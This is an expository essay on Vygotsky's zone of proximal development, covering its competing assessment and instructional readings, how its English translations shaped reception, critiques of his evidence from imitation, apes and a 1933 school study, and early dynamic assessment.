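# The zone of proximal development: a measure of the learner or a product of teaching

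## What the zone of proximal development is and why it is read in two ways

The zone of proximal development ("the zone" for short) is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) proposed the idea in lectures during the last year or so of his life. Psychologists still disagree about what kind of thing this distance is. Some treat it as a fact about the child that a suitable test can reveal. Others think it doesn't exist until somebody starts teaching the child.

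Vygotsky came to psychology late, after studying law and the humanities in Moscow and then teaching school and reviewing books and plays in Gomel. In 1924 some talks at a congress won him an invitation to the Psychological Institute of Moscow University, as the historian of education René van der Veer recounts in *Vygotsky's Theory* (2020). By the early 1930s he was a professor of paedology, a field that tried to combine all the knowledge about children from the separate sciences and that tested schoolchildren as part of its practical work. Valsiner and van der Veer (1993), in *The encoding of distance*, could document no use of the term "zone of proximal development" before a Moscow lecture of 17 March 1933. Vygotsky died the next year. Much of what he left on the subject consists of lecture transcripts and notes, which is one reason people can still argue about what he meant.

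### Mental age, IQ and yesterday's development

The tests of the time worked like this. An examiner gave the child a series of problems of rising difficulty, each matched to the age at which children typically solve it. The hardest level that the child could manage alone fixed the child's mental age. IQ was the ratio of mental age to actual age, times a hundred: an eight-year-old who solved the problems of a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 150, and one who got only as far as a typical six-year-old had an IQ of 75. (Modern tests compare a child with others of the same age instead.)

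In the tests Vygotsky criticized, a solution did not count if the examiner had asked a leading question or shown the first step. Testers took this rule for common sense, but Vygotsky thought it excluded the most useful evidence. What a child solves alone depends on abilities that have finished developing, so an unaided test measures past development. He compared the tester to a gardener who judges an orchard by its ripe fruit and ignores the trees that have yet to bear. The tests also leave out what teachers work on, which is helping pupils move from things they can do to things they cannot yet do.

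Vygotsky also used the zone to explain a puzzling pattern in IQ scores. Researchers in the United States, England and Moscow had followed children through school and found that the scores of most children who started high fell, while the scores of those who started low rose. Yet the children who started high still did best in their schoolwork. Vygotsky's explanation was that many of them came from homes with books, where adults had shown them letters and read to them, so they had already used up much of their zone before starting school.

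This part of the case is weaker than Vygotsky thought. Van der Veer, in *Demystifying Vygotsky's concept of the zone of proximal development*, identifies the pattern as regression towards the mean. Children picked for their extreme scores will tend to score closer to the average next time, partly because luck helped make their first scores extreme. That would happen whether or not any child had a zone of proximal development. The complaint about unaided tests, which is the part of the case that lasted, doesn't depend on this pattern.

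### Two children with a mental age of eight

The standard definition comes from a lecture that *Zone of Proximal Development* (Zaretsky, 2024) dates to 23 December 1933. In Alex Kozulin's English translation, *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development* (Vygotsky, 2011) defines the zone as the distance between a child's level of actual development and level of possible development. The examiner finds the first from the problems the child solves independently, and the second from the problems the child solves "under the guidance of adults or in cooperation with more intelligent peers".

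In his example, two ten-year-olds starting school both have a mental age of eight, which means they can solve the problems a typical eight-year-old can but fail anything harder. Both have an IQ of 80 on the ordinary test, so a school would expect much the same from them.

The examiner then continues the test, now helping each child. He may work through a whole solution and ask the child to repeat it, begin a solution and let the child finish, or ask leading questions. With this help, the first child can solve problems up to the level of a typical twelve-year-old, while the second stops at the level of a nine-year-old. The first child's zone is 12 − 8 = 4 years and the second child's is 9 − 8 = 1 year. Both children were two years behind their age when they worked alone, but with help the first is two years ahead of it and the second is still a year behind.

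These numbers are illustrative and change from text to text. *The Problem of Age* (Vygotsky, 1998), a chapter Vygotsky was drafting for a book on child development, introduces the two children with "let us assume" and makes both eight years old, though the zones are again four years and one. *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017) gives them a mental age of seven, and with help one performs two years above that level and the other six months above it. Vygotsky uses the example to make the logical point that the size of the zone does not follow from mental age. Some of his contemporaries held that it did, so that any child with a mental age of eight would reach ten with guidance. If they had been right, the second test would be unnecessary, because the first would already determine its result.

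The definition does not specify how much help to give. Vygotsky remarks that different researchers demonstrate solutions in different ways, but he does not pursue the point. A leading question reveals less than a complete worked solution, so a child who needs the whole solution may look four years ahead with an examiner who provides it and only one year ahead with an examiner who asks leading questions. The measured size of the zone therefore depends on the kind of help given.

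### What the years stand for

Vygotsky used years of mental age as the unit of measurement, but he wanted to know how far each mental function, such as memory, attention or reasoning, had developed. In *ZBR and ZPD* (ZBR being the Russian initials of the term), Veresov (2017) insists that the two levels in the definition are levels of development of the child's functions, and that the problems are just the instrument for finding them. He compares this to using a map to find your location, which doesn't depend on the map.

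Vygotsky cared most about the higher mental functions, his term for abilities that people form through culture. In *The problem of the cultural development of the child*, he separates a natural line of development, which belongs to bodily growth and maturation, from a cultural line, in which the child works out new methods of reasoning and masters cultural forms of behaviour. Remembering a face because it was striking would belong to the natural line, while deliberately memorising a list with the help of words or marks on paper would belong to the cultural one. The difference is that a person can direct a higher function on purpose.

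Vygotsky thought that every higher function appears twice in a child's life, first between people and later as something the child does alone. Speech was his model case. Van der Veer describes how a child learning a skill first follows a parent's instructions, then repeats them aloud while working, and finally only thinks them, so that the child is now giving the instructions as well as carrying them out.

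Partway through its development, a function is too weak for the child to use alone but strong enough to use with help. Vygotsky compared these maturing functions to the buds and flowers in an orchard. He thought the second test indicated future development because it revealed them. If a child can solve a problem today only with guidance, the functions involved are still maturing, and in time the child should be able to solve it alone.

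Inferring maturing functions from the problems a child solves with help would be a mistake if the examiner gave so much away that the child merely copied. Vygotsky answered that a child can copy with understanding only what is already nearly within reach, and the inference depends heavily on that claim.

Vygotsky also distinguished learning a skill from developing. An adult who learns to type gains habits that may be very useful but do not change the rest of the adult's thinking. Typing draws on functions that finished developing long ago. By contrast, he held that when a child learns to write, this sets off mental changes as far-reaching as those of learning to talk. He also thought that a child who has mastered addition has only begun to develop in that respect.

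Vygotsky used the Russian word *obuchenie* for what goes on in school. It covers teaching and learning as one joint activity and has no exact English equivalent. Where an English text has him claim that "learning" or "teaching" runs ahead of development, the original word includes both the teacher's part and the pupil's.

Skill is easier to distinguish from development in typing than in most classroom learning. When a child who could not count learns to count, this is plainly a step in learning, but Zaretsky asks where the development is. That question can't be answered from the definition alone, which is based on the problems a child solves with help. The child might solve them by picking up a trick or by starting to think in a new way.

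### The two readings

On the assessment reading, the zone exists in the child before anyone tests for it, and help makes it visible. On the instructional reading, teaching creates the zone and the functions that develop in it, which would not otherwise arise.

Both readings have support in Vygotsky's own writing, sometimes in the same paper. He first defines the zone as a difference between two levels, which an examiner can find by testing, and a few pages later calls creating the zone the essential characteristic of teaching. Veresov concludes from the second statement that the zone does not exist until the child starts interacting with an adult or a more developed peer. Van der Veer leans toward the first reading, tracing the concept to the practice of intelligence testing and arguing that this origin contradicts the interpretations now current in the West, although he adds that Vygotsky's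 own use of the concept clashed with the rest of Vygotsky's work.

Scholars also disagree over how seriously to take the famous definition. Zaretsky (2021) says in *One More Time on the Zone of Proximal Development* that Vygotsky offered it provisionally, to persuade teachers and paedologists who were used to judging children by unaided tests to look at aided work too. That is plausible, but the two children appear in all three texts, each time with a gap that an examiner measures, so the testing side of the idea can't have been just a concession to one audience.

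Suppose a teacher asks a nine-year-old girl how many handshakes there will be if four people each shake hands once with everyone else. She guesses eight, then twelve. The teacher says, "Start with one person. How many hands does she shake?" The girl counts three, then two new handshakes for the next person, then one more, and answers six. The two readings differ on whether she already had the ability to solve the problem before the hint.

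On the assessment reading, the girl already had the ability in an unfinished form. She could keep track of pairs once something got her started, and the hint did that. A classmate who hears the same hint and goes on guessing lacks this ability, and the difference between them must have existed before the teacher spoke. The result is therefore a fact about the girl, which the school can record next to her mental age and use to decide what she should study next.

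On the instructional reading, the girl and the teacher first solved the problem together, with the teacher supplying the plan and the girl carrying it out. She may have been ready to use the hint, but that doesn't mean she already had a plan of her own. The answer "six" matters less than whether she has started to form an orderly way of counting that she will later direct by herself and use on problems unrelated to handshakes. A record of the result would then describe the girl and the teacher together, and a different teacher might have started something different, or nothing.

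The disagreement matters most in practice when the hint fails. If the zone already exists in the learner, a careful examiner who does not find it can conclude that the girl is not ready, and it makes sense to give her easier work. If teaching creates the zone, the fault may lie in the teaching, and it makes sense to try another way of helping. Her success would not show which reading is right, because both allow for a pupil who fails alone and succeeds after a hint.

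A language model, an AI system that produces text, can fail a problem when the prompt only states it but solve it when the prompt adds a worked example or suggests a first step. Anyone measuring the model must then decide whether the better prompt revealed an ability the model already had or supplied part of that ability.

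## How the idea reached English-speaking psychology

English-speaking psychologists learned about the zone slowly and in pieces, through translations that specialists still criticize. Veresov thinks these translations distorted the idea so much that English and Russian readers now work with two different concepts. If he is right, the two readings of the zone could be a result of translation, and a good translation might end the argument. Judging this requires knowing which texts reached English, when, and what the translators changed.

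### The Russian texts

Vygotsky mentioned the zone in only eight published texts, all from 1933 and 1934. Dowling, in *Vygotsky's Notion of the ZPD*, lists them: five lecture transcripts made by stenographers, two book chapters and one manuscript. Dowling could find English versions of only five of the eight.

Two of the eight matter most here. Vygotsky gave the standard definition in a December 1933 lecture at the Bubnov Pedagogical Institute in Leningrad. In the 1934 paper *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, he claimed that teaching creates the zone.

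Vygotsky's 1934 paper and his December lecture both came out in Russian in 1935, the year after his death, in a collection on children's mental development and *obuchenie*. The paper was the first chapter and the lecture the third. According to a note to Kozulin's translation of the lecture, the editors were L. V. Zankov, Zh. I. Shif and D. B. Elkonin, and the lecture appeared on pages 33 to 52. Russian readers in 1935 could therefore find the zone described in one book both as a measured gap and as a product of teaching.

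### Two early translations

Vygotsky's last book did not appear in English until 1962, when MIT Press published *Thought and Language*, a version cut from 324 pages to 168. The title also mistranslates the Russian word *rech'*, which, as Gillen (2000) points out in *Versions of Vygotsky*, means speech and is never a synonym for language.

This version, as Dowling quotes it, defines the zone as a tester would. The "discrepancy between a child's actual mental age and the level he reaches" with assistance "indicates" the zone. That wording is careful, because a discrepancy can indicate the zone without being the zone itself.

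A year later Joan Simon translated the 1934 paper and called the idea the "zone of potential development". According to Dowling, Simon recalled in 1987 that Alexander Luria, Vygotsky's student and colleague, had approved the phrase. But it is a loose translation. The Russian adjective, *blizhaishii*, is the superlative of "near" and means "nearest" or "next", while "potential" could cover anything the child might ever reach.

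The 1962 book used "proximal", which at least keeps the sense of nearness. Dowling prefers "proximate" because "proximal" is an anatomical term for a part close to the point of attachment, and so suggests something inside a body that already exists. The dictionaries he uses support his reading of the Russian. But probably few teachers who talk about proximal development are thinking of anatomy, and the choice of "potential" seems more consequential than the choice of "proximal".

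### *Mind in Society*

*Mind in Society* (1978), the book that made the zone famous, was published under Vygotsky's name, but its editors put it together. In the early 1970s, Luria gave rough translations of two of Vygotsky's works to Michael Cole, an American psychologist who had been a postdoctoral fellow in Moscow and felt he owed Luria a favour. Cole (2012) recalls in *Comments on prior Comments* that he could not persuade the publisher to print them, and that he half agreed with the publisher because the work looked dated and he expected it to lose money. He and three colleagues, Vera John-Steiner, Sylvia Scribner and Ellen Souberman, therefore made a selection from the two manuscripts and added some applied essays to show how the theory could be used in practice. The chapter on the zone comes from this added material.

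Cole was relieved to be done with the book. Then the philosopher Stephen Toulmin reviewed it in the *New York Review of Books* under the title "The Mozart of Psychology", and sales and citations rose sharply. Yasnitsky, in *Lev Vygotsky*, dates the "Vygotsky boom" from that year and writes that the zone then became synonymous with Vygotsky's name.

The editors wrote in the preface that they had taken "significant liberties", leaving out some passages and inserting others from elsewhere for clarity. They conceded that they "may have distorted history" but hoped they had kept Vygotsky's meaning.

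Most of the editors' sixth chapter, published in 1978, is a shortened version of the 1934 paper. That paper has its own plain definition, but the better-known one in the chapter, with its "actual" and "potential" levels, appears to come from the December lecture. The editors thus inserted a definition from one text into the argument of another without indicating that they had done so. The full 2017 translation of the paper is nearly 2,000 words longer than the chapter and restores a passage on paedology.

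### How much the zone mattered to Vygotsky

Gillen thinks the 1978 book gave the idea more importance than Vygotsky did. He gave the famous definition in passing, to a lecture audience, as if he were explaining a term already in use. The book presents it in what looks like a scholarly paper, so it reads as an original proposal. Gillen suspects he thought the concept neither important nor original, and she finds that he discussed it directly in only two contexts, the assessment of learning and children's pretend play.

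She has reason to question whether the idea was original to Vygotsky. She cites van der Veer and Valsiner's report that Vygotsky himself said the idea was not his, and that Stalinist critics later used this admission against him. In the December lecture, Vygotsky also credits someone called Oehl with the maxim that learning should run ahead of development, which most people now quote as Vygotsky's own.

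Vygotsky's texts are evidence against Gillen's view that he thought the zone a minor idea. In the 1934 paper he introduces it as "a new concept of extreme importance", needed to properly answer how teaching relates to development. In the December lecture he ranks it among the strongest tools that paedology has. He may have been exaggerating for his audiences, but these are odd things to say about an idea he thought minor. The 1934 paper also gives a third context for the zone, since its main subject is neither testing nor play. The record does support a weaker version of Gillen's doubt. Vygotsky discussed the zone in eight texts over two years, several of them transcripts, and these do not amount to a worked-out theory. Seth Chaiklin, whom Veresov quotes with approval, also denies that the zone was Vygotsky's central concept.

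### The later translations

Between 1987 and 1999, Plenum published six volumes of Vygotsky's *Collected Works* in English. The first contains a much fuller version of the book that English readers knew as *Thought and Language*. The fifth, from 1998, contains *The Problem of Age*, which did not appear in Russian until 1984.

The translators of these volumes worked from a Soviet edition of the 1980s, whose text of *Thinking and Speech* differs in many places from the one printed in 1934. In a preface that Cole reprints, Robert Rieber and David Robinson also warn readers not to assume that the Russian text is pure. They report that Luria could not find the Russian original of one well-known essay, so he had Elkhonon Goldberg produce a replacement by translating the English version back into Russian.

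Kozulin's translation of the December lecture followed in 2011, and Stanley Mitchell's translation of the 1934 paper in December 2017. The two texts that the 1978 editors had spliced together were now available separately. Earlier in 2017, Veresov had complained that the 1934 paper still lacked a full English translation, though his account of the translations omits Simon's.

Veresov observes that almost everyone still quotes the 1978 text, even though newer versions exist. OER Africa (2024) offers teachers an edited extract from it and, in the introduction, recommends the zone as a way of working with "a learner's potential".

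### What the wordings change

The critics' complaints come down to four choices of words.

| | *Mind in Society* (1978) | Later translation | Reading the 1978 wording favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the examiner finds the levels | "determined by" and "determined through" problem solving | "determined" and "defined with the help of" tasks (Kozulin) | Critics disagree |
| The level with help | "potential development" | "possible development" (Kozulin) | Assessment |
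| Who helps, besides adults | "more capable peers" | "more intelligent peers" (Kozulin) | Neither |
| *Obuchenie* | "learning" | "teaching" (Mitchell) | Assessment, weakly |

Veresov mainly objects to the word "determined", which in English can mean either "found out" or "caused". He argues that the Russian definition allows only the first sense, since the problems are just the examiner's instrument. A reader of the 1978 version can take the second sense and suppose that the problem solving causes the levels. Veresov connects this mistake with Lambert and Clyde's complaint in 2000 that the zone reduces the learner to passivity and dependence on the adult. He says one could expect nothing else if an adult's tasks really produced the zone.

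This seems to me too much to hang on one verb, and the phrase around it points the other way.

"As determined by" normally introduces a measurement of something that already exists, as in "the age of the bone, as determined by carbon dating". Dowling, who compares several of the translations, takes the 1978 definition to describe a measurement. Lambert and Clyde could also have got their idea of a passive learner from the words "under adult guidance", which are in the Russian too.

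Poehner and Lantolf (2021), in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*, read the 1978 verb "determined" as Veresov does, to mean "made possible by, dependent on", but they object to the definition for the opposite reason. Veresov thinks the verb gives the adult too large a part in the zone, whereas they think the definition as a whole encourages people to treat the zone as a property of the individual. They worry that testers will then assume the abilities were in the child all along. Since specialists draw such different conclusions from one sentence, its wording is unlikely to have strongly influenced ordinary readers in either direction.

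The correction also creates a difficulty for Veresov. If the problems only identify the levels, the levels must already exist, as the assessment reading holds. But he also holds that the zone does not exist until the child starts interacting with someone more advanced. He anticipates this objection and replies that the problems identify the levels, while development itself begins when child and adult start solving problems together. However, child and adult also solve problems together in an aided test, so the examiner's help would set off what the examiner is trying to locate. Veresov's comparison with a map, which does not change the traveller's location, works for the unaided level but much less well for the aided one.

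The case against "potential" is better. Poehner and Lantolf take potential development to mean an aptitude, and possible development to mean only "a glimpse of what might be worked toward". English speakers do talk about a pupil's potential as something the pupil already has, which a school can bring out or waste. Anyone who starts from that sense will naturally expect a test to reveal the zone. Veresov also prefers "possible", though he accepts that "potential" is broadly true to the Russian.

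Veresov explains that by "more capable peers" Vygotsky meant children at a higher level of intellectual development. Later writers changed "more capable" to "more competent", and then replaced the peer with a "more knowledgeable other". A classmate who can add fractions may know more about fractions without being more advanced in mental development. The change makes it easier to mistake coaching in a skill for work in the zone, but it does little to settle whether the zone exists before the help begins.

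The translation of *obuchenie* affects the sentence on which the instructional reading depends. In the 1978 chapter, learning creates the zone, whereas in Mitchell's translation, teaching does. A pupil can learn alone from a book, so "learning" does not necessarily involve a teacher. Myra Barrs, who edited Mitchell's translation of Vygotsky, prefers "teaching" because the paper is about pedagogy, but she warns that it hides the pupil's side of the Russian word. On its own, "teaching" could suggest that the teacher makes the zone and the pupil merely receives it.

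Simon's 1963 title already used "learning", so the 1978 editors did not start this habit. The newer translators have not quite dropped it. Mitchell uses "teaching" in his title but "learning" in his first sentence. Vygotsky recommends teaching that runs ahead of development in Mitchell's translation, but "learning" that does so in Kozulin's.

Kozulin's 2011 translation also adds a mistake by calling the "level" of actual development a "zone" in one sentence. Vygotsky's definition has two levels and one zone between them. Veresov objects that the mistranslation leaves readers with a second zone and no account of its boundaries. Dowling goes further and describes three zones, one of actual development, one of proximate development and one outside development, which he compares to ice, water and vapour.

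### What people wanted the zone for

The psychologists who took up the idea used it for different purposes. Luria used it in diagnosis, to help tell children with a lasting mental handicap from children who had fallen behind for other reasons. In 1979 the American psychologists Ann Brown and Lucia French published an article on what the zone implied for intelligence testing in the year 2000. Like Simon, they called it the "zone of potential development". Brown later worked on graduated prompts, a form of testing that counts how many hints a child needs. These uses required the zone to differ between children and to be something an examiner could record.

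Others wanted an account of how adults help children learn. In 1976, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and two colleagues had published their scaffolding experiment on how a tutor helps young children with a task. Courtney Cazden, who studied language in classrooms, connected scaffolding with the zone in 1979. Gillen credits the use of the zone in research on mothers and young children mainly to Bruner, Barbara Rogoff and James Wertsch, and suggests that researchers should cite them more often and Vygotsky less. She quotes van der Veer and Valsiner's observation that Vygotsky never discussed conversations between mothers and young children, although people who study these conversations feel obliged to mention him.

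Cole and his Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition were working on the larger problem of how a culture shapes a person's thinking. Cross-cultural psychologists could show that people from different cultures performed differently on tests, but they could not explain how culture had this effect. In his chapter of Wertsch (1985), *Culture, communication, and cognition*, Cole uses Luria's expeditions to Central Asia in the early 1930s as an example. Luria found that Uzbek villagers who had joined collective farms gave more abstract answers to some reasoning problems than villagers who still lived in the traditional way. But because he relied on interviews and standard European tasks, and never studied how Uzbek adults worked with one another, he could only guess at what had produced the difference.

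Cole wanted to study people and their social surroundings as parts of one system. He called the zone the place "where culture and cognition create each other". A zone in this sense involves at least two people, so a score for one of them would leave out most of what interested Cole.

### Whether translation caused the split

The 1934 paper is the strongest evidence against blaming the translators, because it contains both the measured gap and the claim that teaching creates the zone. Veresov quotes that claim from the 1935 Russian edition, so no English editor added it. In his 1933 lecture on play, Vygotsky likewise says that play creates the zone.

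Mitchell's translation is a useful check because Barrs reports that he did not know the 1978 version when he made it, so he could not have copied its emphasis. His text contains both statements. Even scholars who work from the Russian originals disagree, as van der Veer and Veresov favour different readings.

The dates also fit poorly. The 1962 definition already described a gap measured by a tester, and Bruner's scaffolding experiment was published two years before *Mind in Society* (1978). The book's editors were not trying to promote a fixed inner potential, either. In their introduction, Cole and Scribner praise Vygotsky for attacking the idea that adult intellectual functions are preformed in the child and waiting for a chance to appear.

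Poehner and Lantolf suggest, more modestly, that translation may partly explain the divergent interpretations, which is plausible. For decades most English readers knew the zone from a single chapter. In that chapter, the most quotable sentence used the word "potential", the claim about teaching had become a claim about learning, and the editors had cut the passage on paedology that would have reminded readers where the testing came from.

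## The zone as a gap that testing reveals

A gap between two test scores doesn't by itself show anything about how a child is developing, because an examiner who helps enough can get almost any child to the right answer. The testers of Vygotsky's day ignored aided solutions for roughly this reason. They assumed that a child can copy anything, so copying reveals nothing about the child's mind. Vygotsky thought they were wrong about copying, and the assessment reading depends on whether his reasons are sound.

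### The argument from imitation

Vygotsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. A child can make use of help only if the child understands it.
2. To understand help with a problem, the child needs the mental functions that the problem calls for, at least in a partly developed form.
3. If those functions had fully developed, the child would have solved the problem alone.
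4. So when a child fails alone and succeeds with help, the functions involved are still maturing.

In chapter 6 of *Thinking and Speech*, he uses examples from chess and mathematics to illustrate that a demonstration helps only a person who is already close to the solution. Someone who can't play chess won't be able to play a match even if a master shows him how. Someone who knows arithmetic but is stuck on a hard problem will solve it as soon as he sees a demonstration. Someone who has never studied higher mathematics can watch another person solve a differential equation (an equation about rates of change) without getting any closer to solving it himself.

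Vygotsky says that a child always does better with help than without it, but only up to a limit, which is lower for some children than for others. If anyone could imitate anything, two children with the same mental age would both solve every problem once the examiner helped them, and there would be no point in testing them with help.

### Hints that give the answer away

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a beginner who barely knows how the pieces move can beat a strong player if a master whispers every move. Similarly, if the teacher tells the girl with the handshake problem that the answer is six, she can give the right answer while understanding only the word "six". So if "making use of help" means getting the right answer, it is false that children can use only help they understand.

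Vygotsky avoids this problem by definition. In *The Problem of Age*, he uses "imitation" to mean carrying out an intellectual operation with understanding, though with someone else's help, which excludes mechanical copying. This makes the claim safe but nearly empty, because it now amounts to saying that a child who imitates with understanding understands. The examiner then has the difficult task of deciding whether the child has understood or merely copied. This is hardest with one of the methods Vygotsky lists, in which the examiner demonstrates a whole solution and asks the child to repeat it.

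He does offer a way to tell, borrowed from animal psychology. When a learner grasps a solution, errors drop from 100% to zero at once, without practice, whereas when a learner drills a habit, they fall slowly over many repetitions. But the test can't distinguish grasping a solution from being told the answer, because a girl who hears "six" also goes from always wrong to always right in a single step.

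A new problem would show whether a child had understood the help or had only been given the answer. With five people the answer is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. A girl who was only told "six" has no way to work this out, whereas one who understood the hint "Start with one person" does. Later testers built such checks into their procedures, but Vygotsky doesn't mention one when he describes the aided test.

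The arithmetic example raises a different difficulty: a person can fail alone and succeed with help even though every function involved matured years ago. In *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development in Relation to Teaching* (Vygotsky, 2011), the December 1933 lecture, Vygotsky himself gets stuck on a problem, then sees how to solve it as soon as someone starts it on the blackboard. As an adult, he was not still developing his arithmetic. Perhaps he had missed a trick or misread the question, and saw his mistake when the solution was begun. Vygotsky uses the example to support his claim that imitation has limits, but it is also a counterexample to step 3. With a child, the examiner would at least have to check that the failure extends to a whole family of similar problems.

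Vygotsky had another reason for thinking that learning draws on unfinished functions. A three-year-old has better attention, memory and intelligence than a child of eighteen months, yet a child who starts learning to talk at three finds it harder and does it less well. If learning relied on finished functions, a later start would always be easier. He concluded that every subject has a best period for learning it, while the relevant functions are still forming, and that a child can start too late as well as too early. But the comparison isn't fair. As he notes himself, a child may start talking late because of a general mental delay, and that delay could also explain the difficulty.

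Vygotsky also predicts that a child will do alone tomorrow what he does with help today. As evidence, he cites an American researcher, McCarthy, who found that children of three to five could do certain things only under guidance or in a group, and that children of five to seven mostly did those same things alone. Almost any theory would predict this, since older children do most things better. It would be more useful to know whether the younger children went on to master the tasks they had managed with help sooner than those they had failed even with help, but Vygotsky does not report this.

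### Köhler's apes

Much of Vygotsky's confidence about the limits of imitation came from the work of Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied how chimpanzees solve problems with sticks and other tools. Sceptics suspected that the animals were only copying people. One chimpanzee, for example, had travelled by ship and could have watched sailors use brooms and poles. Köhler therefore tested what chimpanzees could copy. In Vygotsky's retelling, an ape was as helpless with an action beyond its mental development as he himself was with higher mathematics, and it could copy only the kinds of action that it could also work out alone.

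Vygotsky concluded that if an ape does no better after a demonstration than it does alone, it has no zone of proximal development, because the difference between the two levels is zero. He said Köhler had missed this. A trainer can teach the ape to ride a bicycle but not to solve harder problems for itself. Children do get further with help, so Vygotsky argued that only they can learn through instruction in the full sense.

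The contrast helps the assessment reading because it suggests that help does not always produce a gap. If every creature showed the same gap, we might reasonably suspect that it measured only the help.

But the claim about apes is hard to test as Vygotsky states it. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, he says that an animal able to imitate an intellectual action will also, "in certain circumstances", perform a completely analogous one independently. If a chimpanzee solves a puzzle after a demonstration, a defender of the claim can reply that it would eventually have solved the puzzle alone. To rule this out, researchers have to leave chimpanzees alone with a puzzle for a long time before showing them anything.

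Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, in a study published in 2024. For three months the chimpanzees had a puzzle box and everything they needed to work it, but they failed to open it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group. Fourteen others later learned the skill, and the way it spread indicated that they were learning from each other. These animals needed a model to learn something they had not managed before, so Vygotsky's flat claim that apes have no such gap no longer holds.

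A weaker version of Vygotsky's claim about apes might hold. Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello argued in 2009 that apes copy only what they could have invented alone, a range they called the "zone of latent solutions", echoing Vygotsky's term. The 2024 result is evidence against their view too, at least for that puzzle. But working one box is much less than the general growth of intellect that Vygotsky thought apes incapable of. His case about children doesn't depend on apes anyway, because a child's imitation can have informative limits whatever chimpanzees do.

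### The school study of 1933

The argument from imitation gives a reason to expect that a school can use the gap to predict something about a child's future. Vygotsky also claimed to have evidence of this, which he described in the December lecture.

The study divided children by their IQ when they entered school and by the size of their zone, where a large zone meant more than three years and a small one meant less than two. Both the high-IQ and low-IQ groups included children with large zones and children with small ones. To see whether IQ or the zone governs progress, Vygotsky asked whether children with similar IQs or children with similar zones would progress more alike. He reports that children with similar zones did, even when their IQs had differed at school entry.

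He used "progress" to mean both the change in a child's IQ during the school years and "relative achievement", which is how much a child improves on his own starting point. In one of his examples, a pupil who reads 20 words a minute on entering school reads 30 a year later, while a classmate goes from 5 to 15. The first pupil still reads twice as fast, but the classmate has the higher relative achievement because his speed has tripled.

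This choice of outcome limits what the study can show. The children with the highest IQs still did best in absolute terms, so a head teacher could have gone on using IQ to predict which pupils would come top of the class. In *The Origins of Dynamic Assessment*, Poehner (2008) says the study showed that the zone predicted school performance better than IQ did, which is a broader claim than the comparison Vygotsky describes.

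The result also can't be checked. Vygotsky says the study was done on a massive scale, and that he could have taken 40, 400 or even 4,000 children as his example instead of four. But he doesn't give the number of children, any averages, or any measure of how alike the groups were. Poehner notes that he also didn't record precisely what help the children got. The grouping leaves out every child whose zone was between two and three years, and comparing only the extremes makes a difference look larger than it is across a whole school.

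Even if the result is correct, measurement error could explain it. Imagine two children who both score a mental age of eight, but one had a bad day and is really at nine. The examiner's help adds two years to what each can really do, so they reach eleven and ten, and their zones come out as three years and two. At the next ordinary test, the child who had the bad day does better and appears to have developed faster. The size of the zone then predicts progress even though the children don't differ in what is maturing, because the aided session is simply a second measurement of each child's ability. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that took a second test without help, and Vygotsky doesn't mention one.

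### Readers among non-readers

The lecture includes a companion result that has attracted much less attention. Some children could already read when they started school and others could not. In Moscow and Leningrad, most had classmates like themselves, but in the provinces many readers were among non-readers, or the other way round. Vygotsky compared children who matched their classmates with children who didn't, again at high and low levels of IQ. Children in the same situation progressed more alike than children with the same IQ, and Vygotsky says this pattern was stronger than the one for the zone.

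The mismatch harmed both kinds of pupil, though not equally. A child who could read could be the best pupil in a group of non-readers with almost no effort, so he learned very little, while a non-reader among readers worked hard and failed to catch up.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the useful facts are all about the child. Whether a boy matches his class depends on the class as much as on him. If the school moves him to another class, his prospects change, although his IQ and his zone stay the same.

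Vygotsky used this gap to advise on which class a child should join. Each class has an "ideal mental age", the level at which a child gets the most out of the work. If that level is below the child's own or too close to it, the child has nothing to learn, and if it is too far above, he can't follow. Vygotsky held that the best distance equals the child's zone of proximal development, so a child with a mental age of eight and a zone of two years belongs in a class pitched at ten. He acknowledged that this rested on studies of individual pupils rather than on large-scale statistics.

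The figure of ten is puzzling because the two children in Vygotsky's standard example both had a mental age of eight, but with help one reached twelve and the other nine. A class pitched at ten would be within the first child's reach but beyond the second's. A flat rule of two years above mental age would make sense only if every child with a mental age of eight could reach ten with guidance, a view he rejected. Perhaps he was thinking of a child whose zone happened to be two years.

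Vygotsky claimed that children from homes with books had used up much of their zone before school. Poehner agrees with van der Veer and Valsiner that this is strange, because one would expect the zone to move ahead of the child as the child develops. He suggests that Vygotsky had two kinds of help in mind. If the examiner works from a fixed list of hints for a fixed set of problems, a child can use up the zone by reaching the point where the hints add nothing. There is no such point if the examiner makes up the help while working with the child. The psychologists who turned the zone into a testing procedure were also divided between fixed and improvised help.

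### From a gap to a procedure

Dynamic assessment is any testing in which the examiner helps or teaches the person being tested and records how they respond. Poehner (2008), in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, separates "interventionist" methods, in which the examiner follows a script, from "interactionist" ones, in which the examiner responds freely to the learner. A script lets examiners compare large numbers of people, but an examiner following one may see exactly what a child needs and not be allowed to offer it.

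Milton Budoff, an American psychologist, did the earliest work of this kind outside the Soviet Union. He suspected that ordinary intelligence tests underrated many children from poor families, whose home culture differed from the school's. Luria's studies of underachieving Soviet pupils gave him the idea of familiarizing children with the test before judging them. A child first took an established test, such as a version of Raven's matrices, in which the child has to find the missing piece of a pattern. The examiner then taught strategies for such problems in a standard way, and the child took the test again.

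Budoff sorted the children into high scorers, who did well from the start; gainers, who improved after the training; and nongainers, who did poorly both times. He was most interested in the gainers. A school looking only at the first test would have grouped them with the nongainers, but he took their improvement as a sign of how well they could learn in future.

Budoff's measure differs somewhat from Vygotsky's. Vygotsky's examiner records what the child does while receiving help, whereas Budoff's second test is unaided and so measures what the child has kept. This deals with the problem of help that gives away the answer, because a child who copied without understanding will gain little on the retest. But a gain may mean only that the child has got used to an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Budoff would not have minded, since he wanted to remove the effect of unfamiliarity, but such a gain falls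 well short of showing that a mental function is maturing. He reported the results to school officials but, as Poehner notes, offered no teaching programme based on them.

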